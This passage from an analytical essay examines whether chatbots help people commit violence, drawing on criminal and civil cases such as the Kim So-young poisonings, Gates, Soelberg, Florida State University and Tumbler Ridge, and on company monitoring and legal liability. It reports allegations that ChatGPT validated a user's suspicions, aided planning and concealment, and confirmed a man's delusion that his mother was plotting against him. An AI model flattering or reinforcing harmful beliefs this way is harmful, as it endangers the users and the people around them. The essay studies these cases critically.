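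The court rejected her account of her motive. The medical evidence showed no post-traumatic stress disorder, and her messages with the men gave no sign that any of them had tried to assault her. The court concluded that she mainly wanted financial gain, with some hostility toward men and poor judgment also playing a part. The gains were small. 서 (2026), in *김소영은 왜 남성들에게 약물을 먹였나…108쪽 판결문 보니[사건실화]* goes through the 108-page judgment and mentions 68,000 won of fried chicken and about 57,000 won for a taxi, each worth roughly $50 or less.

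Prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. The judges gave several reasons for choosing life imprisonment, including Kim's abusive childhood and the fact that her intent was conditional rather than direct.

The trial court's findings are not final, because both sides have appealed. *‘Gangbuk Motel Serial Killings’ Case Involving Kim So-young Goes to Appeal* (Seo, 2026) reports that Kim appealed the day after the sentence and that prosecutors followed on 2 September, objecting to the partial acquittal and the sentence. Kim's side denied the charges again at the first appeal hearing in October. The appeal court planned to finish hearing arguments in December, according to 이데일리's *'강북모텔 연쇄살인' 김소영 2심 첫 재판…12월 변론 종결* (2026).

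### Why proof of intent is not proof of uplift

The judges had to decide what Kim knew when she acted, not what she would have done without ChatGPT. Her chat log is much weaker evidence on the second question, as a simple calculation shows.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{P(\text{question in the log} \mid \text{explanation})}{P(\text{question in the log} \mid \text{alternative})}$$

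Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the attackers who understood a medicine's dangers had asked a chatbot about them, compared with 2% of those who didn't understand. The strength of the evidence, which is the ratio of these two rates, is then 25, and a judge who began 50% sure that the defendant understood should end up about 96% sure. Attackers who depended on the chatbot's answer and those who would have gone ahead anyway both have reason to ask. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second leave such a question in their logs, the strength is only 1.2. Someone who began by thinking there was a 10% chance that the answer made the difference should raise this to about 12%.

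It is also hard to believe that ChatGPT's answers helped Kim much. If the court is right about her motive, she wanted the men unconscious so that she could get food and money out of them. By January she already knew that the medicine could knock them out. Learning that it might also kill them did not help her, and it should have stopped anyone who only wanted the men to sleep. The reply that contributed most to her conviction was a warning that she ignored.

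Kim's knowledge of the danger made the killings murder rather than a lesser offence, but someone who gave the men the same medicine without that knowledge could also have killed them.

ChatGPT is more likely to have added to the risk if the prosecution's version is right. Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Kim Soyoung in 'Gangbuk Drug Serial Murders'* (2026) reports that prosecutors described planned killings in which Kim checked the likelihood of death in advance. Someone who wanted to kill could use confirmation that a medicine is lethal, and might be more willing to start after getting it. But the court didn't find direct intent, and Kim could have got the same confirmation from a package leaflet. As the judges noted, ChatGPT wasn't her only source.

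The findings support the claim that using AI left a record of what the murderer knew. Nam Eon-ho, a lawyer for the victims, went further than the findings by calling the case the first drug-linked serial murder in which AI was "a tool for murder".

### What Kim learned from the men who survived

The man who lost consciousness in December later messaged Kim that he might never have woken up. Asia Business Daily's *Because of Theft Complaint... 'Motel Serial Murder' Kim Soyoung Feigned Psychiatric Treatment* reports that, according to the indictment, she then asked ChatGPT about the dangers of sleeping pills and went on to commit further offences. If that order is right, the victim warned her before the chatbot did, and his message may have prompted her to ask.

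The December man is often described as the first victim because he was the earliest in the original indictment. Prosecutors later added charges dating back to October 2025, and Kim was acquitted on one of the charges. Citing the judgment, 서 reports that several of the men lost consciousness before the two deaths. Kim had had prescriptions for sleeping pills since August 2025, according to police statements in Asia Business Daily's *Suyu-dong Serial Murder Suspect in Her 20s Aware of Lethal Drug Risk*.

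By the end of January, Kim had the medicine, had access to victims who trusted her, and had already seen what the medicine did, so she shouldn't be compared to an uninformed person with a search engine. Prosecutors allege that what she saw made her more dangerous, because she escalated after an earlier victim fell into a coma. A repeat attacker learns something from each attack that a chatbot would otherwise have to supply, so the information a chatbot could add shrinks with every victim.

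Several men had passed out and then woken up, and Kim could have wrongly concluded from this that the medicine was safe. ChatGPT's reply corrected any such belief. Someone with a conscience would have stopped after reading it, and the two deaths would not have happened.

The December conversations are harder to assess because Financial News quotes Kim's questions from that month without ChatGPT's replies. Kim was worried about the police, and a reply that calmed her might have made her more willing to continue, whereas advice to contact the hospital or a lawyer might have discouraged her. If ChatGPT contributed to the later deaths, it more likely did so in these conversations than through its January answer.

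### The Gates case

Prosecutors dropped the criminal charges against Cheryl Gates, a school therapist in Charlotte, North Carolina, and she has not been found guilty. News reports disagree about whether she faces charges, mostly because some came out before the charges were dropped.

Cheryl Gates's husband, James, became severely ill in July 2025 and recovered. In September he found a handwritten note that listed substances, some marked "lethal", and mentioned ChatGPT. He went to the police, and detectives arrested Gates on 10 October 2025. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg Police Department's *CMS Employee Charged with Attempted Murder* (2025) lists the charges as attempted murder, contaminating food or drink, stalking and damage to property. According to NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025), investigators said that she had used ChatGPT "and other online tools"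 to research lethal drugs.

Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to state court filings cited in Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. Twin Cities News Talk's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that prosecutors couldn't prove an "overt act", meaning a concrete step toward the crime. Investigators had too little preserved physical evidence and too few medical records. By November 2026, no criminal charges were pending against the wife.

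The charges against her have been dropped, so articles that describe her as charged with attempted murder were correct in October 2025 but are now out of date. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had given the police information "as part of their investigation into this case", which could suggest that an investigation is still under way, but there is no current prosecution. No court has decided whether anyone poisoned James Gates, so she has not been acquitted.

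On 5 November 2026, a man sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT "encouraged, planned and helped to execute and conceal" his wife's attempt to kill him over several months. According to the complaint, she first used the chatbot for work and household questions, then turned to it about her marriage. ChatGPT allegedly acted as an "echo chamber" for her belief that her husband was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing, and gave her detailed practical instructions. The suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*.

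OpenAI replied that safety is a top priority and that it had banned the user, expanded its crisis resources, and strengthened ChatGPT's safety features. The lawsuit is pending, and the complaint's account of the conversations and their effect remains an allegation.

If the complaint is accurate, this case is much better evidence of possible uplift than Kim's, because it involves months of encouragement as well as tailored instructions.

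Showing uplift, however, would also require evidence that someone poisoned James Gates, that the conversations changed what that person did, and that the person would have been less likely to do it without them. Prosecutors couldn't prove even the first beyond reasonable doubt. A civil jury only has to find a claim more likely true than not, so the lawsuit could succeed on evidence that wasn't enough for a prosecution. The lawsuit could also produce much fuller chat logs than the screenshots in the complaint.

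Cheryl Gates allegedly presented some of her questions as self-protection. According to the complaint, she asked about a poisonous plant and said her husband might feed it to her. When she asked about autopsies, ChatGPT allegedly told her she was asking "for exactly the right reason". Someone who really feared being poisoned could ask much the same questions, and a chatbot cannot check which spouse is dangerous. But a frightened person mainly needs to know how to recognise a poisoning and whom to call, and has little need for the help with planning and concealment that the complaint describes. A chatbot could refuse that help without deciding who is telling the truth.

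### Soelberg and reinforced delusion

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in their Connecticut home and then killed himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled his paranoid delusions, according to Space Daily's *ChatGPT blamed for US murder-suicide in lawsuit* (2025). Because Soelberg is dead, no criminal court will examine his state of mind.

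A second suit began in federal court the same month. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the complaint accuses ChatGPT of telling Soelberg he had uncovered a global conspiracy and that his conversations had given the program a soul. ChatGPT allegedly also told him that his friends were trying to kill him, and that his mother was spying on him and had already tried to kill him. Soelberg had struggled with alcohol abuse and had divorced in 2018.

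OpenAI asked the federal court to stop the case because it overlapped with the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling lets both lawsuits proceed, but it doesn't decide whether ChatGPT produced the alleged statements or whether they led to the killing.

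The argument that the same information is freely available elsewhere hardly applies here. Nobody claims that the chatbot taught Soelberg anything useful for killing his mother, which took no special knowledge. It allegedly contributed only to his wish to kill her. He could have found other people's conspiracy theories through a search engine, and might have met believers on an online forum, but neither would normally have told him that his own mother was plotting against him.

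It is unclear whether Soelberg would have killed his mother without ChatGPT. People with persecutory delusions sometimes attacked relatives long before chatbots existed, and such delusions often focus on whoever lives closest. His chat logs could help answer the question by showing whether he or the chatbot first suggested that his mother was spying on him. If he raised the idea and the chatbot agreed, it may have strengthened a belief that was already dangerous. If the chatbot raised it, its contribution was probably larger. A psychiatrist could also compare the dates of the chats with his letters, messages to friends and medical records to see whether the belief grew faster once he began discussing it with ChatGPT.

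### Questions about the aftermath

Some suspects ask chatbots about the aftermath of an attack as well as the attack itself. In April 2026, Florida prosecutors charged Hisham Abugharbieh with murdering two University of South Florida doctoral students, one of whom was his roommate. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body a few days before the pair disappeared. They say ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous, and that he then asked how anyone would find out. In a criminal case in Bengaluru, India, the questions to a chatbot also concerned the aftermath.

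Courts can use such questions to infer planning. Their bearing on uplift depends on when the person asked them. A question asked after an attack can't have contributed to it, though it could affect a later one, as Kim's December questions might have. A question asked beforehand could affect the decision to attack, because fear of being caught deters some people. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment does.

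A chatbot could raise the chance of an attempt by making an offender feel safe from discovery, or lower it by answering truthfully that police solve many such cases, often with evidence from phones and computers. The reply that prosecutors attribute to ChatGPT in the Abugharbieh case gave no practical help and, if the charge is true, did not deter him.

Kim asked about punishment before the first death and carried on. The answer didn't deter her, though it might deter other people.

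### Earlier trials that relied on search histories

Prosecutors were reading out defendants' internet searches long before ChatGPT. Three poisoning trials show how similar the older evidence was.

In 2015 a New York jury convicted Lacey Spears of murdering her five-year-old son. Prosecutors cited her online research into the effects of the substance that killed him. The defence blamed the hospital that treated him.

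Erin Patterson, an Australian, stood trial in 2025 for the deaths of three relatives of her estranged husband. Prosecutors showed that in May 2022, more than a year before the deaths, someone using her computer had looked at a web page about a deadly mushroom. Patterson said the poisoning was a terrible accident. The jury convicted her of three murders and one attempted murder.

In July 2025, a Colorado jury convicted James Craig, a dentist, of murdering his wife. The evidence included searches about poisons, some about whether an autopsy would detect them. His lawyers suggested that she had taken her own life.

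In each trial, the searches served the same purpose as Kim's chat logs. They helped the prosecution argue that the defendant knew about the danger and had thought about it in advance, while the defence blamed an accident, suicide or someone else's mistake. None of these defendants is known to have needed a chatbot, since search engines and what they already knew were enough.

Chatbots may still add to the risk, because these cases include only people for whom searching worked. Anyone who gave up on confusing search results never went to trial. Craig also had medical training, so he could probably interpret what he found better than most people.

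Chat logs reveal more than search histories. A search history shows the words someone typed and the pages they opened, but usually not what they read or how they understood it. A lawyer can plausibly say that a client opened a page by accident and closed it again. A chat log also contains the answer and whatever the person asked next. Users tend to explain themselves to a chatbot in full sentences, so the log may include a grievance, a claimed reason for asking and a reaction to the reply. Chat logs are therefore better evidence of intent, and they may lead to more convictions even if chatbots do not increase the number of crimes.

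For the three cases with the most detail, the table separates facts that a search could have supplied from the rest.

| Case | Legal status | Alleged or proven contribution of the chatbot | Would search have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Guilty at trial, under appeal | Warning that too many sleeping pills could kill (in the judgment) | Almost certainly |
| Gates | Charges dropped, civil suit pending | Facts, tailored instructions and months of approval (alleged) | For the facts, probably; for the approval, no |
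| Soelberg | No criminal trial, civil suits continuing | Agreement that his mother was plotting against him (alleged) | No |

In these three cases, the chatbot seems to have added less where a court has better established its part. With so few cases, this could be coincidence, but criminal courts mainly need to establish what a defendant knew, and plain factual questions to a chatbot are good evidence of that. Claims that a chatbot encouraged someone come up mostly in civil suits, where a plaintiff has to show that the company's product contributed to the harm. Those suits are recent and unresolved, so courts have made the fewest findings about encouragement, which is the most worrying kind of contribution.

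### Which cases reach court

The number of such cases will grow as more people use chatbots, even if chatbots have no effect on violence. Suppose the police uncover 100 planned poisonings and assaults every year, and attackers use chatbots about as often as everyone else does. If 5% of them discuss their plans with a chatbot, five cases a year will include an incriminating chat log. If 40% do so a few years later, 40 cases will. Newspaper readers would see an eightfold increase in "chatbot crimes", while the number of attacks stayed at 100.

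We also can't tell from the length of the list whether chatbots help or hinder attackers. Suppose 1,000 people who want to hurt someone discuss it with a chatbot. In all three of these hypothetical scenarios, 20 of them attack someone and end up in court.

| Invented case | Attacks if there were no chatbots | Attacks with chatbots | Cases in court | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots encourage | 15 | 20 | 20 | +5 |
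| Chatbots make no difference | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Chatbots dissuade | 30 | 20 | 20 | −10 |

An investigator would see the same 20 court files in each scenario. The files would not include the ten people who changed their minds in the last scenario, because courts don't open files on people who calm down before committing a crime.

The list also includes only offenders who were caught. People who leave frank questions in an account under their own name are probably less careful than average. The effect on estimates of uplift is unclear. Careless offenders may gain the most from a chatbot because they know the least. But if a chatbot helped a careful person commit a crime that looked like a natural death, the case would not be on the list, and the list would understate the danger.

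Chat logs can serve as evidence only if they survive and someone reads them. Police usually need a suspect before they can examine a device. In the Gates case, the investigation began because a husband found a piece of paper. Without it, the conversations might have stayed unread and his illness unexplained.

Even when a log survives, the public sees only part of it. Prosecutors choose the questions that best show guilt, and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the replies that make the company look worst. News coverage of Kim's conversations repeats her questions many times, while Financial News quotes a single reply. The Gates lawsuit emphasises the replies because it is against the company that made the chatbot. A fair assessment would need the whole conversation, including any refusals, advice to seek help and signs that the person was also using a search engine. The defence can put some of this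 before a court, but it has little reason to publish a passage in which the chatbot urged the defendant to stop.

Counts of cases can also confuse readers. The headline in Tom's Guide calls the Gates case the tenth "homicide" that ChatGPT has been accused of abetting in less than two years, but James Gates is alive and brought the lawsuit himself. The number counts accusations and doesn't show how many of the incidents would have happened without the chatbot.

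The largest gap in the evidence from criminal cases is the number of people who ask similar questions and hurt no one. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot in a year whether a medicine can kill, and ten of them later hurt someone. In hindsight, the question will look like an obvious warning sign in all ten cases, though only one in 10,000 people who asked it became violent. Court files can't show how many people asked, or how many of those who hurt no one were ever at risk of doing so.

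Researchers could learn more from criminal cases if they took every planned poisoning and assault that the police in one area recognised over several years, including those with no digital evidence, rather than starting from cases that mention a chatbot. Two people could then read each full file separately and record the same facts, especially the order of events. Kim had the medicine months before she asked whether too much of it could kill, so the answer can't explain how she got it. If attackers in 30 of 40 chatbot cases already had the means and knowledge they needed before they first asked, information from the chatbot could have been decisive in at most ten.

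Such a review would set an upper limit on one kind of uplift. It would be less useful for measuring encouragement, because a person can have the means for years before a conversation makes them want to use them. To measure encouragement, the reviewers would need to compare how the person wrote about the victim before the conversations began, during them and just before the attack.

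## What companies detect, report and answer for in court

Court files leave out people who ask a chatbot about violence and then hurt nobody, but the companies' records include them. A company could in principle count how many users raise the subject and what share of them it later connects to an attack. So far, companies have published only fragments of this information.

### What the published numbers cover

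*How People Use ChatGPT*, a large 2025 study by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, estimates that 700 million people send ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. The study used automated classifiers to sort a sample of messages by topic. The topics include health, writing and relationships, but not violence, so a question about a poison would be hidden in a broader category.

OpenAI also publishes threat reports, which describe misuse it has stopped. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises one from February 2026, which says the company banned accounts linked to romance scams, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. These are mostly organised schemes. A person planning to hurt a relative is usually acting alone and wouldn't show up in such a report.

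The figure most relevant to ordinary violence is the number of referrals, in which a company contacts the police on its own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also didn't give its number of users. Based on its 700 million weekly users in 2025, 200 referrals would be one for every 3.5 million users. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI didn't say how many accounts it banned or paused, or how many chats it ended.

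Without those details, the number of referrals is a poor measure of how many users are dangerous. If OpenAI lowered its standard for calling the police, referrals would rise even if users behaved as before.

Companies could publish more useful statistics. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A similar estimate for threats against a particular person would give researchers a denominator. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to including bans or referrals by country.

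Police also ask OpenAI for user data. Between July and December 2025, the company received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in 62 of them. It received 224 requests for other account data and disclosed data in 146. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. These figures cover every kind of crime. Since there were only 75 content requests, police either usually recover chat logs from suspects' devices, which they can do without asking OpenAI, or rarely look for them.

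According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. The FBI alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could use the record to judge his intent, but not whether ChatGPT calmed or encouraged him.

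In the other case, Anthropic's reviewers reported a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). Anthropic made two such referrals within six weeks and has published no threshold for making them, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026).

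The reports describe no attack in either case. The referral may have prevented one, or there may have been no attack to prevent.

### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation reaches the police. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, look for signs of violence in what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case to a deeper investigation that assesses the risk against structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. It does not report most bans to the police, and banned users can appeal.

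The company needs several stages because real plots are so rare. Suppose that a share *b* of users are planning an attack, that the automated system flags a share *s* of them, and that it also flags a share *f* of everyone else. The chance that a flagged user is really planning an attack is:

$$P(\text{plot} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If one user in a million is a plotter, and a system catches 90% of plotters but wrongly flags one in 1,000 other users, about 0.09% of the users it flags would be plotters. The table shows the results at every stage for 100 million users. In this invented case, the first reviewers pass on 80% of the flagged plotters and 1% of the other flagged users. Investigators then refer 75% of the plotters who reach them and 5% of the others.

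| Stage | Plotters remaining | Others remaining | Plotters as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 100 million | 1 in a million |
| Automated flag | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Human review | 72 | 1,000 | 1 in 15 |
| Police referral | 54 | 50 | About half |

By the end, about half the referrals concern people who were never going to attack anyone, and the process has missed 46 of the 100 plotters. If the investigators lowered their threshold and referred 90% of plotters and 20% of the others, they would catch about 11 more plotters and send the police to 150 more harmless people.

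Real results could easily be worse than this calculation, in which each stage removes most of the remaining false alarms. Every stage works from much the same conversation, so someone who writes convincingly about killing a neighbour, as a joke or for a novel, may fool both the software and the reviewers.

The system also depends on what people reveal. A man who announces that he will kill his son is much easier to detect than someone who asks whether too many sleeping pills can be fatal. Kim So-young asked questions like the latter in Seoul, and OpenAI said they wouldn't have raised an alarm. A detector sensitive enough to catch her would also flag many patients, parents and nurses, so monitoring probably works better for threatened assaults than for unannounced poisonings.

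### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned the account, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at a nearby school, before dying by suicide. This timeline and the count of 27 injured come from a lawyer's column, 정 (2026), *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*.

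NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports that OpenAI told the Canadian authorities the banned user had evaded its detection and opened a second account. NPR also cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff had been alarmed enough to consider alerting the police. The families who are suing allege that the safety team recommended reporting the user and that executives overruled it. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved, and says the conversations justified a ban but didn't meet its higher internal standard for contacting the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police.

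정 notes that nobody has established how specific the conversations were, or whether a report would have prevented the killings. The police would have had to take the report seriously, have legal grounds to act, and do something that still had an effect eight months later. But a report would have given them a chance to intervene.

After the attack, OpenAI found the second account and gave it to the police. It also promised Canada that it would get better at catching banned users who return and would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. Its April 2026 policy describes the criteria for a referral as flexible, so the user need not have named a target, a means and a time, which removes an obvious reason for not reporting someone. But the policy still requires the risk to be imminent, and reviewers in June 2025 might reasonably have disagreed about whether an attack eight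 months away was imminent.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further changes. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks, even if that detail is available elsewhere online.

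Ending a conversation could stop a chatbot from encouraging violence, but it also removes any chance that the chatbot will dissuade the person. Whether this helps prevent ordinary violence depends on whether the chatbot was encouraging or dissuading the person, and OpenAI has not yet published anything that would settle that.

### Are stored chats a risk for the offender?

A chatbot company may keep a user's questions, have staff examine them and pass them to the police. Someone planning a poisoning might therefore run a greater risk of being caught by asking a chatbot than by looking up the same information in a library book. If would-be attackers know this, some may decide not to ask, or not to attack. Others may be caught before they can act, and a conviction may stop an offender who would otherwise have poisoned someone else.

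People look things up less when they think someone is watching. Jon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had fallen after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Most of the people who stopped reading them were presumably harmless. A wife who fears that her husband is poisoning her might also avoid asking a chatbot about it if she expects the police to misread her question.

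Stored chats deter only those who think about them, and Kim's questions about her own criminal liability suggest that she didn't.

Most people's next-best source is a search engine, so a chatbot should be compared with that rather than with a book. Search companies keep records too, and the earlier poisoning trials relied on search histories. After an arson attack in Denver killed five people in 2020, the police found suspects by asking Google who had searched for the address. "Private" browsing doesn't stop the search company from receiving the query. A chatbot is probably still somewhat riskier for an offender than a search engine, because a chat log usually reveals more than a search history and chatbot companies have started to make referrals from what they read. That difference is much smaller than the one between a chatbot and a book.

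Deleting a conversation doesn't reliably get rid of it either. For several months in 2025, a US court required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as part of a copyright lawsuit brought by a newspaper. Most users probably didn't know the lawsuit would affect their chats when they deleted them.

Models that people run on their own machines are a more serious exception, because no company reviews the conversations. The police may still find a record on the computer, but only once they have a reason to look. If monitoring pushes the most careful offenders towards such models, companies will mainly detect careless ones. Detecting them still protects some victims, but a fall in the number of threats a company detects wouldn't prove that fewer people were making plans.

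### How the law asks what would have happened otherwise

Civil suits for negligence involve a comparison like the one behind marginal uplift. The plaintiff usually has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care and that the harm was a foreseeable result of breaching it. Courts often do not treat the defendant as the legal cause of harm from someone else's deliberate crime, unless the defendant had reason to expect the crime.

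A chatbot could add to violence without any victim being able to meet the first test. If the chance of harm is P₁ with the chatbot and P₀ without it, and the chatbot prevents no attacks, the share of attacks in which it made the difference is:

$$\frac{P_1 - P_0}{P_1}$$

In the earlier invented example, 22 of 1,000 people with access to a chatbot injured someone, and 20 would have done so without it. The chatbot therefore accounts for 2 of the 22 injuries, or 9%. That share passes 50% only when the chatbot more than doubles the risk. If a chatbot raised the number of attacks from 20 to 30, it would be responsible for a third of them, but any of the 30 victims who relied on the statistics alone would lose in court. US courts have sometimes required evidence of a doubled risk in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals. A victim of violence would normally have more than statistics, because the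 chat log may show the attacker's plan changing after a particular reply.

Criminal law sets a higher standard of proof, and the comparison depends on the charge. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a heroin dealer could not get a longer sentence for a customer's death unless the customer would have lived without the heroin. An accomplice to a killing can be guilty on much less. In an 1894 case about a judge who had helped a group of killers, an Alabama court held that help is enough if it made the killing easier, even if the victim would have died anyway. The difficult part is usually the accomplice's mental state. The accomplice generally has to intend the crime to succeed, and it isn't obvious whose intention would count when the help came from a program.

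### The Florida State University cases

The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 killed two people and has led to at least three legal actions against OpenAI. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, says that ChatGPT advised Ikner on his choice of weapon and on when the campus would be busy. More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in the criminal case against Ikner, according to court filings reported by NPR.

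In April 2026 Florida Attorney General Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said his prosecutors would have charged a human adviser with murder, but acknowledged that he didn't know whether the company could be criminally liable. His office demanded OpenAI's internal policies and training materials on threats. In September he said he would press for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets a crime, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). His push for new penalties suggests he isn't confident in the existing ones.

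One victim's widow sued in May. According to Martin, she argues in her complaint that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when a user's plans might need a police investigation. A survivor filed a second federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers, that the information was widely available online, and that the chatbot didn't encourage anything illegal. In court, it has asked the judge to dismiss the widow's suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting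 Suit*).

The public-sources defence is a claim about causation, and its strength depends on what the plaintiff says OpenAI did wrong.

| Allegation | Comparison the court would have to make | Does public availability answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT supplied useful facts | The same person with a search engine | Largely, if he would have found and combined them |
| ChatGPT encouraged the attack | The same person without the encouragement | No |
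| OpenAI failed to warn the police | The same person after a warning | No |

OpenAI has a good argument against the first allegation. Facts about firearms and about a campus are easy to look up separately, and a student already knows the campus. The messages could weaken this argument if ChatGPT combined the facts after the user's purpose had become clear, or strengthen it if every question looked innocent when he asked it. A search engine wouldn't have detected his purpose either, but the failure-to-warn claim is about what OpenAI should have noticed.

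The defence fits poorly with OpenAI's October policy, because there would be little reason to withhold facts that are available elsewhere if withholding them made no difference. OpenAI can answer that a precaution may be sensible even when its benefit is small or uncertain. US courts also generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

### A duty to warn

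The Tumbler Ridge suits rely much less on what ChatGPT told the user. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 of them in federal court in California: seven filed in April, thirty on 2 September, and one on 21 September by the province of British Columbia and the local school board. The province wants OpenAI to pay for policing, health care and a replacement school.

Its first claim rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has applied this duty to an AI company. A therapist is trained to assess patients and sees them one at a time, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its employees will never read most of their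 conversations. That difference matters less once an employee has read the conversation and banned the user, as an OpenAI employee did in this case.

정 points out that companies may be held more responsible if they look for danger than if they never look, which gives them a reason not to look. Reporting also carries legal risks. In South Korea, for example, no statute requires a company to report ordinary violent plots, and handing over a user's conversations without an urgent danger to life could breach data protection rules.

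The province also accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, which looks harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting the terrorist group's supporters use their ordinary services, because the companies hadn't consciously taken part in the attack.

### Rice v. Paladin Enterprises

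The closest precedent for liability over instructions is a lawsuit that murder victims' relatives brought against Paladin Enterprises, the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband, who wanted to inherit the boy's money, had hired him. Perry owned *Hit Man* and had followed many of its instructions.

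A trial judge dismissed the case on free speech grounds, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1997. It held that the First Amendment doesn't protect a publisher who intentionally helps people commit murder through detailed instructions. The judges also gave weight to the book's tone, which urged readers on and tried to overcome their reluctance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in 1999 Paladin settled for a reported several million dollars and stopped selling the book.

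The precedent helps OpenAI on intent. Paladin made the ruling much easier to reach by conceding, for the purposes of its motion, that it had intended criminals to use *Hit Man* and that the book had helped Perry. It did so to get a quick decision on free speech. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with crimes. A general-purpose chatbot also has many lawful uses, whereas the court saw hardly any for *Hit Man*.

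Paladin sold its book to strangers and never learned what any of them was planning. A chatbot company can receive a user's plan in writing, and its program then generates an answer for that user alone. If staff read the plan and let the conversation continue, a plaintiff could argue that the company knew more about its customer than Paladin did.

The case also ended without a jury deciding whether the book made a difference, because Paladin conceded that it had helped Perry and then settled. Perry already had a client, a fee and a willingness to kill, and he might have committed the murders without the manual.

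### Rulings so far

The reported rulings on chatbots and violence against others mostly concern where and when the cases will be heard. In September 2026 a federal judge sent Florida's consumer-protection lawsuit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, then asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge suits heard in British Columbia (Proctor 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The ruling in the Soelberg litigation was about whether two suits could run at once.

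An earlier case went a little further. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a maker of chatbot characters, proceed over her son's suicide. The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and allowed claims that the product was defective. The parties later settled, so the case, like Rice v. Paladin, ended before a jury could decide what would have happened without the product.

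## How often chatbots decline medical questions

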